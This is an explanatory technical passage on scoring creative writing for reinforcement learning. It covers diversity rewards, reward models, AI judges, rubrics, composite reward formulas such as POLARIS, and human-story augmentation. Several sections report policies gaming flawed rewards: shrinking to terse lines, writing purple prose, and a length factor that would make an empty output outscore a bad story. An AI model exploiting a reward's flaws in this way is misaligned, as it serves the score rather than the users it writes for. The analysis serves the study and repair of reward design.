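Albalak and colleagues adapted Diversified DPO to GRPO as a baseline for their own method. The reward for a response in this baseline, diversified GRPO, is

$$r = \sigma(q + 5) \times D \times \text{Dev}$$

Here q is a reward model's score and σ is the sigmoid. D is the response's average embedding distance from the other seven in its group. Dev, for deviation, is its average distance from eight responses by the original model. Without Dev, a policy could vary its responses while staying close to the ideas the original model produces most often. The researchers trained versions with and without Dev.

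The quality factor works almost like a pass mark. It is 0.5 when the reward model's score is −5, 0.95 at −2 and 0.993 at 0. Above 0, a better response earns almost nothing extra for quality, while an increase in diversity or deviation still raises the reward by the same proportion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and sampled 64 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In the table, the first three measures are out of 100. "Distinct" counts responses with different meanings. "Distinct and creative" does the same after removing responses that an AI judge rated below the original model's average for the prompt or that were too similar to one of the original model's responses.

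| Model | Quality | Diversity | Deviation | Distinct | Distinct and creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.5 | 12.3 | – | 18.1 | – |
| Diversified GRPO without deviation | 87.5 | 26.0 | 14.1 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| Diversified GRPO with deviation | 77.3 | 34.0 | 25.6 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| Creative priming with deviation | 85.7 | 33.4 | 25.0 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

Adding deviation to diversified GRPO increased the distance between responses but reduced the number with distinct meanings. Much of the distance seems to have come from changes in form. The average response shrank from 261 tokens to 23, and bold text, which the original model used in 81% of its responses, almost disappeared. When a prompt asked what a time traveller first notices in a new era, the original model wrote a full paragraph about a futuristic city. Diversified GRPO wrote one line, beginning "Neon veils the sky, ads flicker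 in reverse on mirrored walkways". The line is striking, but a user who wanted a description would probably want more detail.

Larger groups did not solve the problem. As the group size rose from 8 to 64, deviation increased from 25.6 to 33.5, but quality fell to 69.1 and the number of distinct responses fell to 24.5.

In creative priming, the researchers' own method, the response model stays frozen while a second model learns to write a short hint for each response. One hint told the response model to focus on an object that shouldn't exist in the era. The reward again multiplies quality, diversity and deviation, along with scores for the hints. Training changes only the hints, so it cannot damage the response model's prose. The chooser that selected among GPT-2's sentences had the same advantage. Responses averaged 141 tokens, and about three times as many were distinct and creative as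 with diversified GRPO. These scores came from an AI judge and embedding models, so human readers might not find the responses more creative.

Some of the gain came from the hints alone. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B wrote them, diversity rose from 12.3 to 20.6 and quality stayed about the same, at 91.7.

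## Scoring overall quality with preferences, AI judges and rubrics

The creativity rewards in the previous section each needed a separate quality score, which is the hardest part to check. A designer can check it only against people's judgments, by looking at which of two stories readers choose, which one won more votes, or what a professional changed when editing a story. Disagreement among those people limits how reliable the check can be.

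### How far readers agree

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers to choose between pairs of short literary excerpts. In each pair, a trained writer had written one excerpt and an AI model the other, both imitating the same well-known author. Some AI excerpts came from prompting models of the time, such as GPT-4o, and others from a version of ChatGPT fine-tuned on the author's complete works.

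The table gives the results for writing quality. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The percentages for prompted AI are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI: agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted AI: chose the AI excerpt | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned AI: agreement within the group (kappa) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
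| Fine-tuned AI: chose the AI excerpt | 58% | 70% |

If readers choose each side equally often, a kappa of 0.41 means two of them agree on about 70% of pairs, and 0.08 means 54%. The general readers' preference is still real, because 516 people choosing the AI text 57% of the time is far from chance. Averaging over many readers removes the noise in individual choices, but it doesn't determine whose taste the score should follow, and the two groups had opposite preferences for prompted text.

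The trained readers had also written the human excerpts, so they may have favoured the kind of prose their programmes teach, although nobody judged their own work. But they preferred the fine-tuned model's text to their colleagues', which suggests that they had objected to the usual style of prompted models rather than to machine writing in general.

*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) found the same split among earlier, seemingly contradictory studies. Ordinary readers tended to rate AI text at least as highly as human text, while literary experts preferred the work of professional writers. When the researchers modelled readers' preferences from measurable features of the texts, one cluster, mostly lay readers, gave most weight to readability and rich vocabulary.

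A designer can avoid some of the disagreement by keeping only pairs on which a crowd clearly leans one way. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) did this in *LitBench* with stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts and vote on the results. They paired stories written for the same prompt and dropped pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. They also required the winner to be the later post, so that it couldn't have won by having more time to collect votes. The winner was the longer story in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

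### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

A reward model turns such comparisons into a score for a single text. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number. The Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons, links the scores r of two texts to the probability that a reader prefers the first:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

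If story A scores 1.5 and story B scores 0.7, the predicted probability that a reader prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reader's choice. If the reader chose A, the loss is 0.37 and the update widens the gap between the scores, with a gradient of size 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 on each score. If the reader chose B, the loss is 1.17 and the update narrows the gap, with a gradient of size 0.69. Over many comparisons, the gap settles where the predicted probability matches the share of readers who prefer each story.

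Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, either in this formula or in GRPO.

The formula assumes all readers share one scale. Suppose half the comparisons come from readers like the trained writers, who chose prompted AI text 27% of the time, and half from readers like the general group, who chose it 57% of the time. The pooled figure is 42%, so the reward model learns to score AI text slightly lower than human text, by 0.32, which matches neither group's preferences.

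Fein and colleagues compared several kinds of scorer on their test pairs.

| Scorer | Chose the more popular story |
|---|---|
| Untrained open models with 7–8 billion parameters | 58–60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |
| Trained Bradley-Terry reward model | 78% |
| Language model trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| The same, trained to write its reasons first | 72% |

How the pairs were selected mattered more than their number. A smaller reward model trained on far larger but less carefully filtered sets stalled at 65% or 70%, depending on which filter was missing. Without the length filter, the reward model strongly preferred the longer story.

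The researchers also examined which qualities won votes. They trained a small network to describe the difference between two stories with 32 features and gave each feature a weight. Detailed inner thoughts, references to the story itself and darkly humorous dialogue counted in a story's favour. Sustained first-person narration counted against a story and had the largest weight of any feature. A policy trained on these votes might therefore learn to avoid first-person stories, although no reader had asked for that.

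### Judges that compare and explain

An AI judge needs only a prompt, with no special training. It may give most competent stories the same mark out of ten, so many designers have it compare two stories instead. The order of the stories then affects the verdict. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Writing-Zero* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the higher score to whichever text came first in about 60% of cases. To correct for this, designers usually run each comparison in both orders and keep only the verdicts that stay the same.

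Li and colleagues built the judge in *Rewarding Creativity*, which writes an analysis before it chooses, in stages:

1. Professional screenwriters chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs, without giving reasons.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote an analysis and a verdict for each pair, in both orders. The researchers kept about 1,400 cases in which both verdicts matched the screenwriter's choice.
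3. They trained their own model to imitate those analyses.
4. They then trained it with GRPO on the remaining pairs, and on further pairs for which several strong models agreed in both orders. A correct verdict earned +1 and a wrong one −1. They multiplied the reward by 1.5 for confident mistakes and by 0.5 for confident correct answers, which is shaping in the loose sense.

On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the 32-billion-parameter judge was right 63.1% of the time after the third stage and 68.3% after the fourth. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 62.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0% and a Bradley-Terry model of the same size 54.1%.

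This seems to contradict *LitBench*, in which written reasons lowered accuracy and the Bradley-Terry model did as well as any other judge. Training may explain the difference, because the *LitBench* judge only imitated explanations written by GPT-4.1, while the later judge was also rewarded when its analysis led to the right verdict. The screenwriters' data was also much smaller than the Reddit data, and the Bradley-Terry model may have been a weak baseline, since its score of 54.1% is close to guessing.

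The judge also worked better as a training reward. The researchers trained two story generators that differed only in their reward, and human evaluators preferred the one trained on the judge's verdicts 62.7% of the time. Its stories also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 59.1% to 25.4%, with the rest ties.

### From comparisons to a reward for each story

GRPO needs a reward for each story, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 stories would take 120 comparisons. Jia and colleagues cut this to 15 by picking one story at random as the reference and comparing the others with it. A story that beats the reference gets +1, and every other story, including the reference, gets −1. These numbers serve directly as the advantages.

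The group of four stories from the first section, with quality scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, shows the effect. Assume the judge ranks them correctly and a tie counts as a loss.

| Reference | A (0.2) | B (0.4) | C (0.4) | D (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B or C | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The method discards groups whose results are too one-sided, so it would skip the last row. In the remaining groups, training always favours D and disfavours A, while its treatment of B and C depends on the draw. The reward doesn't reflect the size of each win, so D's large lead over B gets the same +1 as B's small lead over A. This limits the damage from a scorer that wildly overrates one story, but it also means that a great story can get the same reward as one that is slightly above average.

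*Rewarding Creativity* uses the same conversion. *Writing-Zero* has its judge write criteria for each pair of texts, write a critique, and then score each text from 0 to 10. Taking a majority vote over eight critiques raised the judge's accuracy on creative writing only from 57.5% to 59.2%, so most of its errors recurred across critiques.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric replaces the question "which response is better?" with a list of narrower questions. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed a rubric method for questions in medicine and science, where a good answer has many parts. For each question, a strong language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria. Each criterion had to make sense on its own, so a judge could check it without specialist knowledge. The model also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional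 or a pitfall, which the researchers weighted at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. Pitfalls were worded positively, as in "the response avoids misinformation", so a response earned the points by avoiding the error.

The judge then marks each criterion c as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however long the list is. The next table applies the formula to an invented rubric for a story about a lighthouse keeper whose mistake causes a shipwreck.

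| Criterion | Weight | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: the keeper's own choice causes the wreck | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Important: the keeper changes by the end | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Optional: the setting affects the plot | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Pitfall: the story avoids stating its moral | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **1.3 / 2.9 = 0.45** | **1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66** |

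Story B wins without meeting the essential criterion. In a weighted sum, an "essential" criterion just has a larger weight than the others, so a policy can make up for missing it by scoring well on them.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, which they describe as brittle, but the single rating doesn't show how the judge weighed the criteria. In one test on medical conversations, a model trained with these ratings scored 35.9%, while one trained on ratings without a rubric scored 23.9%. Training with rubrics written by people gave 34.8%, and training with rubrics written without a reference answer gave 32.0%. Using one fixed list of general criteria for every question did worse than writing a list for each question.

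The medical test scores answers with a rubric, so it may favour models trained with rubrics. The relative gain over ratings without a rubric was up to 31% on that test, but only up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

Stories also have no reference answers like the ones that improved the medical rubrics. A rubric based on one good story about a shipwreck would list that story's events, so an equally good story with a different plot would score lower. Without a reference, the rubric writer has to use general criteria, such as vivid detail and emotional depth, and the judge has to decide what counts as vivid.

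### Where judges and experts disagree

An expert's edits show in detail what the expert dislikes. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had improved, each scored for quality from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They trained a small reward model to choose the edited version and predict both scores, then tested it on five sets of comparisons, four of them judged by experts.

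| Scorer | Expert writing against AI writing | AI drafts and expert edits | Two human writers | Average of all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on edits | 99.8% | 72.6% | 67.3% | 74.3% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 47.7% | 40.9% |
| Pangram, an AI detector | 100% | 56.5% | 47.3% | 65.0% |

GPT-4o agreed with the experts on only 7.5% of the pairs in the first column, so it nearly always preferred the AI text. But an AI detector got all of those pairs right without measuring quality, so the trained model's near-perfect score there may partly reflect an ability to recognise AI prose. Without that column, the trained model's average falls to 67.9%, compared with 63.5% for o3. The second column is better evidence that the trained model learned something about editing.

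The researchers used the model to select texts and did not train a policy on it. For each draft, they generated 20 edited versions and picked the one the model scored highest. Nine professional writers ranked this version, a randomly chosen edit and the original draft, with 1 as the best rank. The average rank was 1.58 for the highest-scoring edit, 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original.

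The writers agreed with the reward model on 66% of pairs, but agreement depended strongly on the gap between the scores. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring text only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point, and 80% of the time when they were more than 3 points apart. The stories a policy generates for one prompt often score within a narrow range, which strengthens the case for leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

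Newer judges have the same bias. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026), Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. They removed one section from a published computer-science paper, had a model write a replacement of similar length, and had a judge compare it with the original. The judges preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 produced the instructions for writing rubrics, the rubrics favoured the model's version every time.

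This happened because the rubrics listed the paper's claims, methods and results, so a section earned more points the more of them it mentioned. A model's introduction tended to summarize the whole paper and scored well, while the human author lost points for leaving details out on purpose.

### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

To fix this, the Meta researchers treated the expert text as the right answer and revised the rubrics until they favored it. One model wrote rubrics from general instructions. A second model checked how the resulting scores ranked human and model sections, then rewrote the instructions to correct the failures. On held-out papers, the average score for human sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the average for model sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The revised rubrics rewarded selectivity and concision instead of coverage.

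A rubric chosen because it ranks human writing above model writing might only detect which texts came from a model. The researchers tested this by sorting human papers by writing quality. The best-written papers outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the worst by 0.37. A rubric that only detected AI text would not be expected to produce that order. The rubrics still needed a capable judge. When Qwen3.5-27B applied the story rubrics, it ranked model writing above human writing.

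The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B itself with GRPO, using a larger Qwen model as the judge. For stories, the policy continued published fiction from mid-scene. GPT-5.6 judged the final tests, with scores scaled so that the human text gets 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of papers | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
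| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

When the work first appeared in September, the Meta researcher Jason Weston wrote on X that "we've solved the AI slop problem", as Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reported. The human evidence for this claim is 38 blind comparisons between the trained model and the same model before training. The trained model won 16 of 18 on sections of papers and 19 of 20 on stories. The researchers made all 38 judgements themselves, and the 18 on papers concerned papers they had written. Such lopsided results are unlikely to be luck, and they show that the training helped. They don't show that the model's output matched expert writing or that training with the revised rubrics worked better than training with ordinary ones would have.

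The rubric score also did not reflect a large change in style. Sentences in the trained model's stories averaged 27 words, compared with 17 in the human texts and 13 before training. Adding a second reward, computed by a program, for matching human sentence lengths and punctuation lowered the average to 20. The rubric score was 8.2 with and without the second reward.

### The case for preferences and the case for rubrics

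Preferences can capture qualities that nobody can write down. A reader may know that a joke arrives too late without being able to state a rule, and a reward model can learn from the reader's choice alone. *LitBench* offers some support for this. A scorer limited to 32 features that people could name chose the more popular story 61.2% of the time, while the full reward model reached 78%. Better features might close some of the gap, but a written list would probably still miss part of what readers respond to.

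A reward model is also hard to correct because it doesn't give reasons for its scores. If it favors long stories, the designer discovers this by testing for length, and may never think to test whether it penalizes first-person narration. Mistakes in a rubric are easier to find because the criteria are written down. The Meta researchers could read that their criteria rewarded coverage, and the replacement is written in the revised criteria. A designer can also add a rule to a rubric that voters would never have supplied, such as keeping to the point of view the user asked for.

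Inspecting the criteria has limits, though. A more precise criterion, such as "mentions the sea in the first paragraph", is easier to meet without writing well. Broader criteria rely more on the judge's taste, so a judge that prefers AI prose will favour it when deciding whether "the ending feels earned".

The two approaches also overlap. The expert-aligned rubrics came from comparisons in which the human text was assumed to be better, so they are preferences put into words. They are readable, but they depend on whose writing counts as expert. A reward model is the more natural starting point when reliable comparisons are plentiful. A rubric suits a designer who has a few firm requirements or needs to know why a story scored badly.

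### Why test accuracy is not enough

The accuracy figures for all these scorers come from fixed sets of pairs. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that benchmark accuracy can mislead when the policy's outputs differ from the texts in the benchmark.

*LitBench* shows how large the difference can be. Its best reward model scored 78% on stories by Reddit users. The researchers then had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asked 46 people to compare the story the reward model ranked first with the one it ranked last. The readers chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time. Disagreement among readers explains part of the drop. If these readers were as divided as the general readers in the study of literary excerpts, a perfect scorer could match at most about 64% of their choices. But the reward model also scored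 47.8% on the AI drafts and expert edits, slightly worse than guessing.

A rare scoring error barely affects test accuracy but can dominate training. Suppose one story in a thousand ends by praising itself, and the scorer greatly overrates such endings. About five of the 2,480 test pairs would contain one, so misjudging them all would lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. A training run of 100,000 stories, like the one by Baldo and colleagues, would include about 100 such endings even if the policy never changed. Each would receive a large advantage, so the policy would write more of them.

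Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every pair correctly and still make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the texts the policy is likely to write. A less accurate model that separates those texts more widely can improve the policy faster. The same reward model may separate one policy's outputs well and another's hardly at all, so no single accuracy figure can describe how well it will work for training.

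In *Writing-Zero*, the more accurate scorer produced the worse policy. A conventional reward model chose the preferred text in 64.7% of creative-writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the pairwise judge. Yet the policy trained on the reward model came to produce largely unreadable text, while the one trained on the judge kept improving. The experiment changed the training method along with the scorer, so the ±1 rewards may explain some of the difference. The advantage was much smaller for policies that had first learned from examples of good writing. In that comparison, human raters preferred the judge-trained version in 28 cases and the other in 18, and called 120 a tie.

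The Meta researchers saw a subtler version of the problem. Their first set of rubrics ranked expert sections above the model's, as intended. Training on these rubrics raised the model's score from 8.1 to 11.0, above the human level of 10. They then fitted a second set of rubrics to the trained model's weaknesses, and the trained model scored 7.0. A low score was expected because these rubrics were chosen to find fault with that model, but the untrained model scored 10.4 on them. Training had introduced faults that the original model didn't have and that the first rubrics couldn't detect.

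## Combining several scores into one reward

A quality score usually ignores requirements such as a word limit, and training on it alone can make a model worse at following instructions. In *RLMR*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B using only a writing reward model. The model's score on WritingBench, a test of general writing, rose from 6.14 to 7.05. Its accuracy on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions such as word counts, fell from 83.4% to 80.4%, and its average response grew to more than 1,400 tokens. Training only on instruction checks lowered the WritingBench score to 5.73.

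Designers add reward terms for length, repetition, format and instruction following. GRPO needs a single number for each text, so designers also have to decide how to combine these terms.

### Five ways to combine two scores

Suppose a user asks for a 1,000-word story, and each attempt gets a quality score and a length score between 0 and 1. Story A is excellent but much too long, story B is good and about the right length, and story C is poor but exactly the right length. The last column lists the stories that score above the group's average, which are the ones GRPO makes more likely.

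| Method | A | B | C | Above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | |
| Length score | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 | B and C |
| Product | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.20 | B |
| Gate: quality counts only if the length score is at least 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | B |
| Cap: sum, with at most 0.5 for length | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.7 | A and B |
| Group adjustment: quality, minus 0.65 if the length score is below 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.2 | B |

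The sum reinforces story C because full marks for length make up for poor writing. Changing the weights changes how much length is worth in quality points, but the policy can still trade one for the other. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* when they added a length term to the reward. At every weight they tried, the model quickly learned to write shorter answers and its task reward suffered.

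They multiplied instead. Their method scales each reward by

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where ℓ is the text's length, ℓ̄ is the average length in its group and α sets the strength. With α = 1, a text of average length keeps half its reward and one twice as long keeps a third. A wrong answer worth 0 gains nothing from being short. On AIME 2024, the method scored 44.0 with an average of 8,760 tokens, while ordinary GRPO scored 41.0 with 12,885.

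Multiplication removes less of the problem for stories, because a competent story rarely scores exactly 0, as a maths answer can. If every story in a group has a quality of 0.6, their products differ only because of length, so length determines which ones GRPO reinforces. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same advantages as the length score alone. Multiplication also requires scores that are never negative, as do the quality-times-diversity rewards for creativity, because multiplying a reward of −0.6 by 0.5 reduces the penalty to −0.3.

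A gate enforces a requirement strictly, but it treats a near miss like a complete failure. If every attempt in a group fails, the policy learns nothing from that group. A cap suits a quality that the designer wants only up to a certain level. In the table, the cap reduces how much story C gains from its perfect length, but it leaves the overlong story A above average.

### How one term comes to dominate

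GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward, so a term affects training only to the extent that it varies within the group. Suppose one story has a quality score of 0.76 and a length score of 0.2, while another has 0.70 and 0.9. Even if quality has five times the weight of length, the totals are 4.0 and 4.4, so the story with lower quality gets the higher reward. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, notes that components with high variance can dominate the combined reward even when the others have substantial weights.

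*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies GRPO's normalisation to each score separately, then adds the weighted results. A final normalisation across the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing with the number of scores.

Normalising each score separately also preserves information that standard GRPO loses. Suppose two attempts are graded on two pass-or-fail checks, and one attempt fails both. GRPO gives the other attempt the same advantage whether it passes one check or two, because it divides the attempt's lead by the spread of the rewards, and both double when the attempt passes the second check. With separate normalisation, the advantage is 0.71 for passing one check and 1.41 for passing both. In experiments on tool use, mathematics and programming, separate normalisation consistently did better than GRPO.

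None of those tasks involved judging prose, where dividing each score by its spread can still magnify noise in the judge.

Even when two scores have equal spreads, one goal can be easier than the other. Liu and colleagues found that a model often concentrated on the easiest reward whatever the weights. Giving the easy reward only to answers that reached a threshold on the harder one worked better than increasing the harder one's weight. For stories, this would mean rewarding correct length only when the writing is good enough.

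A small weighted penalty can still be a reasonable choice. Cui, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *StoryLens*, trained a model to rewrite stories for particular readers, using a reward model that predicts each reader's satisfaction. Their reward is

$$R = R_{\text{rm}} + 0.15\,R_{\text{length}}$$

The length term penalizes a rewrite only when it is shorter than 0.7 times or longer than 1.3 times the original, so a poor rewrite cannot earn extra credit for having the right length. But the reward model's score has no fixed range, so the weight of 0.15 alone isn't enough to tell how strict the limit is. A rewrite that runs far over can still win if the reward model scores it high enough.

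### The POLARIS rubric

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) uses one reward that combines all of these devices except the group adjustment. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to write whole stories, using 1,388 human stories of up to 4,000 words and prompts that a model had written to match them. Gemini 3 Flash scored each attempt on six strengths and ten faults, with these maximum points.

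| Strength | Points | Fault | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the prompt | 15 | Breaking the prompt's rules | 15 |
| Plot, pacing and ending | 20 | Contradictions and confused point of view | 20 |
| Characters | 15 | Generic language | 15 |
| Voice | 15 | Too much summary or abstraction | 15 |
| Scenes and sensory detail | 20 | Over-explanation and repetition | 15 |
| Theme and emotion | 15 | Drift and padding | 20 |
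| | | Dialogue problems | 15 |
| | | Mechanical errors | 8 |
| | | Predictability | 8 |
| | | Overwrought language | 20 |

The judge can also give a bonus and a penalty of up to 8 points each for anything the list misses. The bonus is removed if the faults total more than half the strengths, so one striking effect can't make up for a badly flawed story. If the strengths are more than 1.5 times the faults, the penalty is capped at 3 points. The raw score is strengths minus faults, plus the bonus, minus the penalty, and ranges from −159 to 108.

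The researchers added the last fault in the table, which deducts up to 20 points for overwrought language, after models rewarded for the strengths began to write purple prose. The models presumably did this because ornate sentences can look like a distinctive voice or rich sensory detail.

The repair only partly worked. On a separate test, GPT-5.4 rated the amount of purple prose at 14.5 out of 20 after training, compared with 15.5 for the original model and 6.8 for GPT-5.4's own stories. The score for forced metaphors fell from 17.4 to 16.3. Both scores remained high even though the reward directly penalised this style.

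### From the rubric to a reward

The program divides the raw score by 108 to get a quality score s, then combines it with penalties for repetition, wrong length and nearly blank output:

$$r = \text{clip}\big((s\,g - 1.5\,p_{\text{rep}} - 0.8\,p_{\text{len}} - p_{\text{blank}})\,\ell,\;-2,\;2\big)$$

Here g is a gate between 0 and 1. It is 0 if the output is nearly blank or the length penalty exceeds 0.8, and it falls gradually as repetition increases. Repetition therefore lowers the reward in two ways. A repetition penalty of 0.2 subtracts 0.3 from the reward and also removes a quarter of the quality score. The clip limits how much one extreme text can influence its group.

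The last factor, ℓ, depends on the story's length n:

$$\ell = \max\left(0.15,\;\sqrt{n/n_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

Rajendhran and colleagues added the square-root length factor because short stories were scoring too well. A shorter text gives the judge fewer sentences to find fault with, so its deductions can be small even if it barely tells a story. They had tried a heavy length penalty, but this often made training unstable. The square root is gentler, since a story at a quarter of its target length keeps half its reward.

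For example, a 500-word story written for a prompt that asked for 2,000 words might have no repetition and a raw score of 81, so s = 0.75. The formula allows stories to fall short by up to 350 words without a penalty, so the lower limit is 1,650. The length penalty is 1 − 500/1,650 = 0.70, just low enough to pass the gate. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.70 from 0.75 leaves 0.19, and the length factor of 0.5 reduces this to 0.10. A 2,000-word story with the same raw score would earn 0.75.

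The factor can also reward stories for being too long. It has no upper limit in the published formula, and the same prompt allows up to 2,600 words without a penalty. A story of that length gets a factor of 1.14, so its reward is 14% higher than that of an equally good story at the requested length. The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this, since its stories averaged 99% of the requested length for requests within the training range.

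### The formula with a negative score

A more serious problem appears when the total is negative, because multiplying it by a number below 1 brings it closer to zero. The table below applies the formula to the same 2,000-word prompt, assuming a short and a long version receive the same raw score.

| Raw score | 2,000 words | 500 words, before the length factor | 500 words, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
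| 81 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 27 | 0.25 | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| −27 | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.40 |
| −108 | −1.00 | −1.56 | −0.78 |

In the last row, the bad story gets a higher reward if it stops after 500 words. An empty output gets an even higher one. Its length and blank penalties are both 1, which total −1.8 after weighting, but the factor of 0.15 shrinks this to −0.27. That is higher than the reward for any full-length story with a raw score below about −29.

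The appendix gives the exact penalties and gate but makes no exception for negative totals. The paper describes the gate as acting on positive reward, but the printed formula would also cancel a negative quality score. Applying the length factor only to positive totals would remove the incentive to write less.

The flaw probably had little effect in this experiment because the starting model already averaged 35 on stories in the training range. It would matter more for a weaker model. A version of Qwen3.5-9B that Rajendhran and colleagues trained only to imitate the human stories averaged −60.6, and at that level the formula would give an empty page a higher reward than a story.

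### A human story in every group

GRPO learns from differences in score among the policy's attempts at the same prompt, and those differences can become very small. To counter this, Rajendhran and colleagues added the human-written story for the prompt to each group of five rollouts. They scored it with the same judge and formula as the rollouts, and trained on its tokens as if the policy had written them.

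The group's mean and standard deviation come only from the five rollouts, so a high-scoring human story doesn't lower the rollouts' advantages. Suppose the rollouts average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the human story scores 0.6. Its advantage is 2, which the method multiplies by a weight that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps. At full weight the result is 0.8, and training makes the human text more likely. If the rollouts' scores were closer together, the standard deviation would be smaller and the same 0.2 gap would give the human story a larger advantage.

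The researchers also trained a model with six rollouts per group and no human story, to isolate the effect of adding the human story. GPT-5.4 judged the results on 180 new prompts. EQ-Bench Longform is a related rubric with 12 criteria.

| Model | Raw score, all lengths | Raw score, 8,000–12,000 words | EQ-Bench Longform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 18.5 | −11.8 | 42.6 |
| GRPO without human stories | 49.7 | 37.7 | 58.2 |
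| GRPO with human stories (POLARIS-9B) | 52.1 | 44.1 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.8 | 24.6 | 57.5 |
| Human writers | 68.7 | 71.4 | 74.2 |

Training on the composite reward produced most of the gain, with or without human stories. The human stories made the most difference for requests well beyond the 4,000-word training limit, although the model then wrote only 72% of the requested length. Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

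EQ-Bench Longform is also an example of how much a weighted sum can depend on one term. Its standard formula gives five times the normal weight to the absence of forced metaphors. The imitation-trained model wrote incoherent, repetitive text with hardly any metaphors, but scored 41.9, above the original model's 32.2 and close to POLARIS-9B's 45.7. With equal weights, which the table uses, its score fell to 26.0.

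Two experienced editors or freelance writers then rated 60 texts for 20 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. With ties counted as half a win, POLARIS-9B won 67.5% of comparisons against the original model (95% confidence interval 55% to 80%) and 51.2% against the larger Qwen3.5-27B, effectively a tie. The raters praised its voice but complained of heavy language and contradictory details. They didn't read stories from the version trained without human stories, so their ratings can't show whether adding those helped.

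### Pushing rule-breaking texts below average

Liao and colleagues designed their reward to keep good writing from making up for a broken instruction. A language model turns each prompt into a checklist, and a text passes only if it meets every item. A text that fails loses enough of its writing score to fall below the group's average.

The necessary deduction depends on the group. If k of its n texts fail, the deduction δ must satisfy

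$$\delta \geq \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where r_max is the highest writing score among the failing texts, the sum covers all the writing scores, and γ is the required distance below the new average. The paper gives an example with scores of 8, 8 and 3, in which only the second text fails. With γ = 1, the deduction is (24 + 3 − 19)/2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with an average of 5, so the failing text gets a negative advantage. A fixed deduction of 1 would have left it at 7, above the average of 6, and training would have reinforced the violation.

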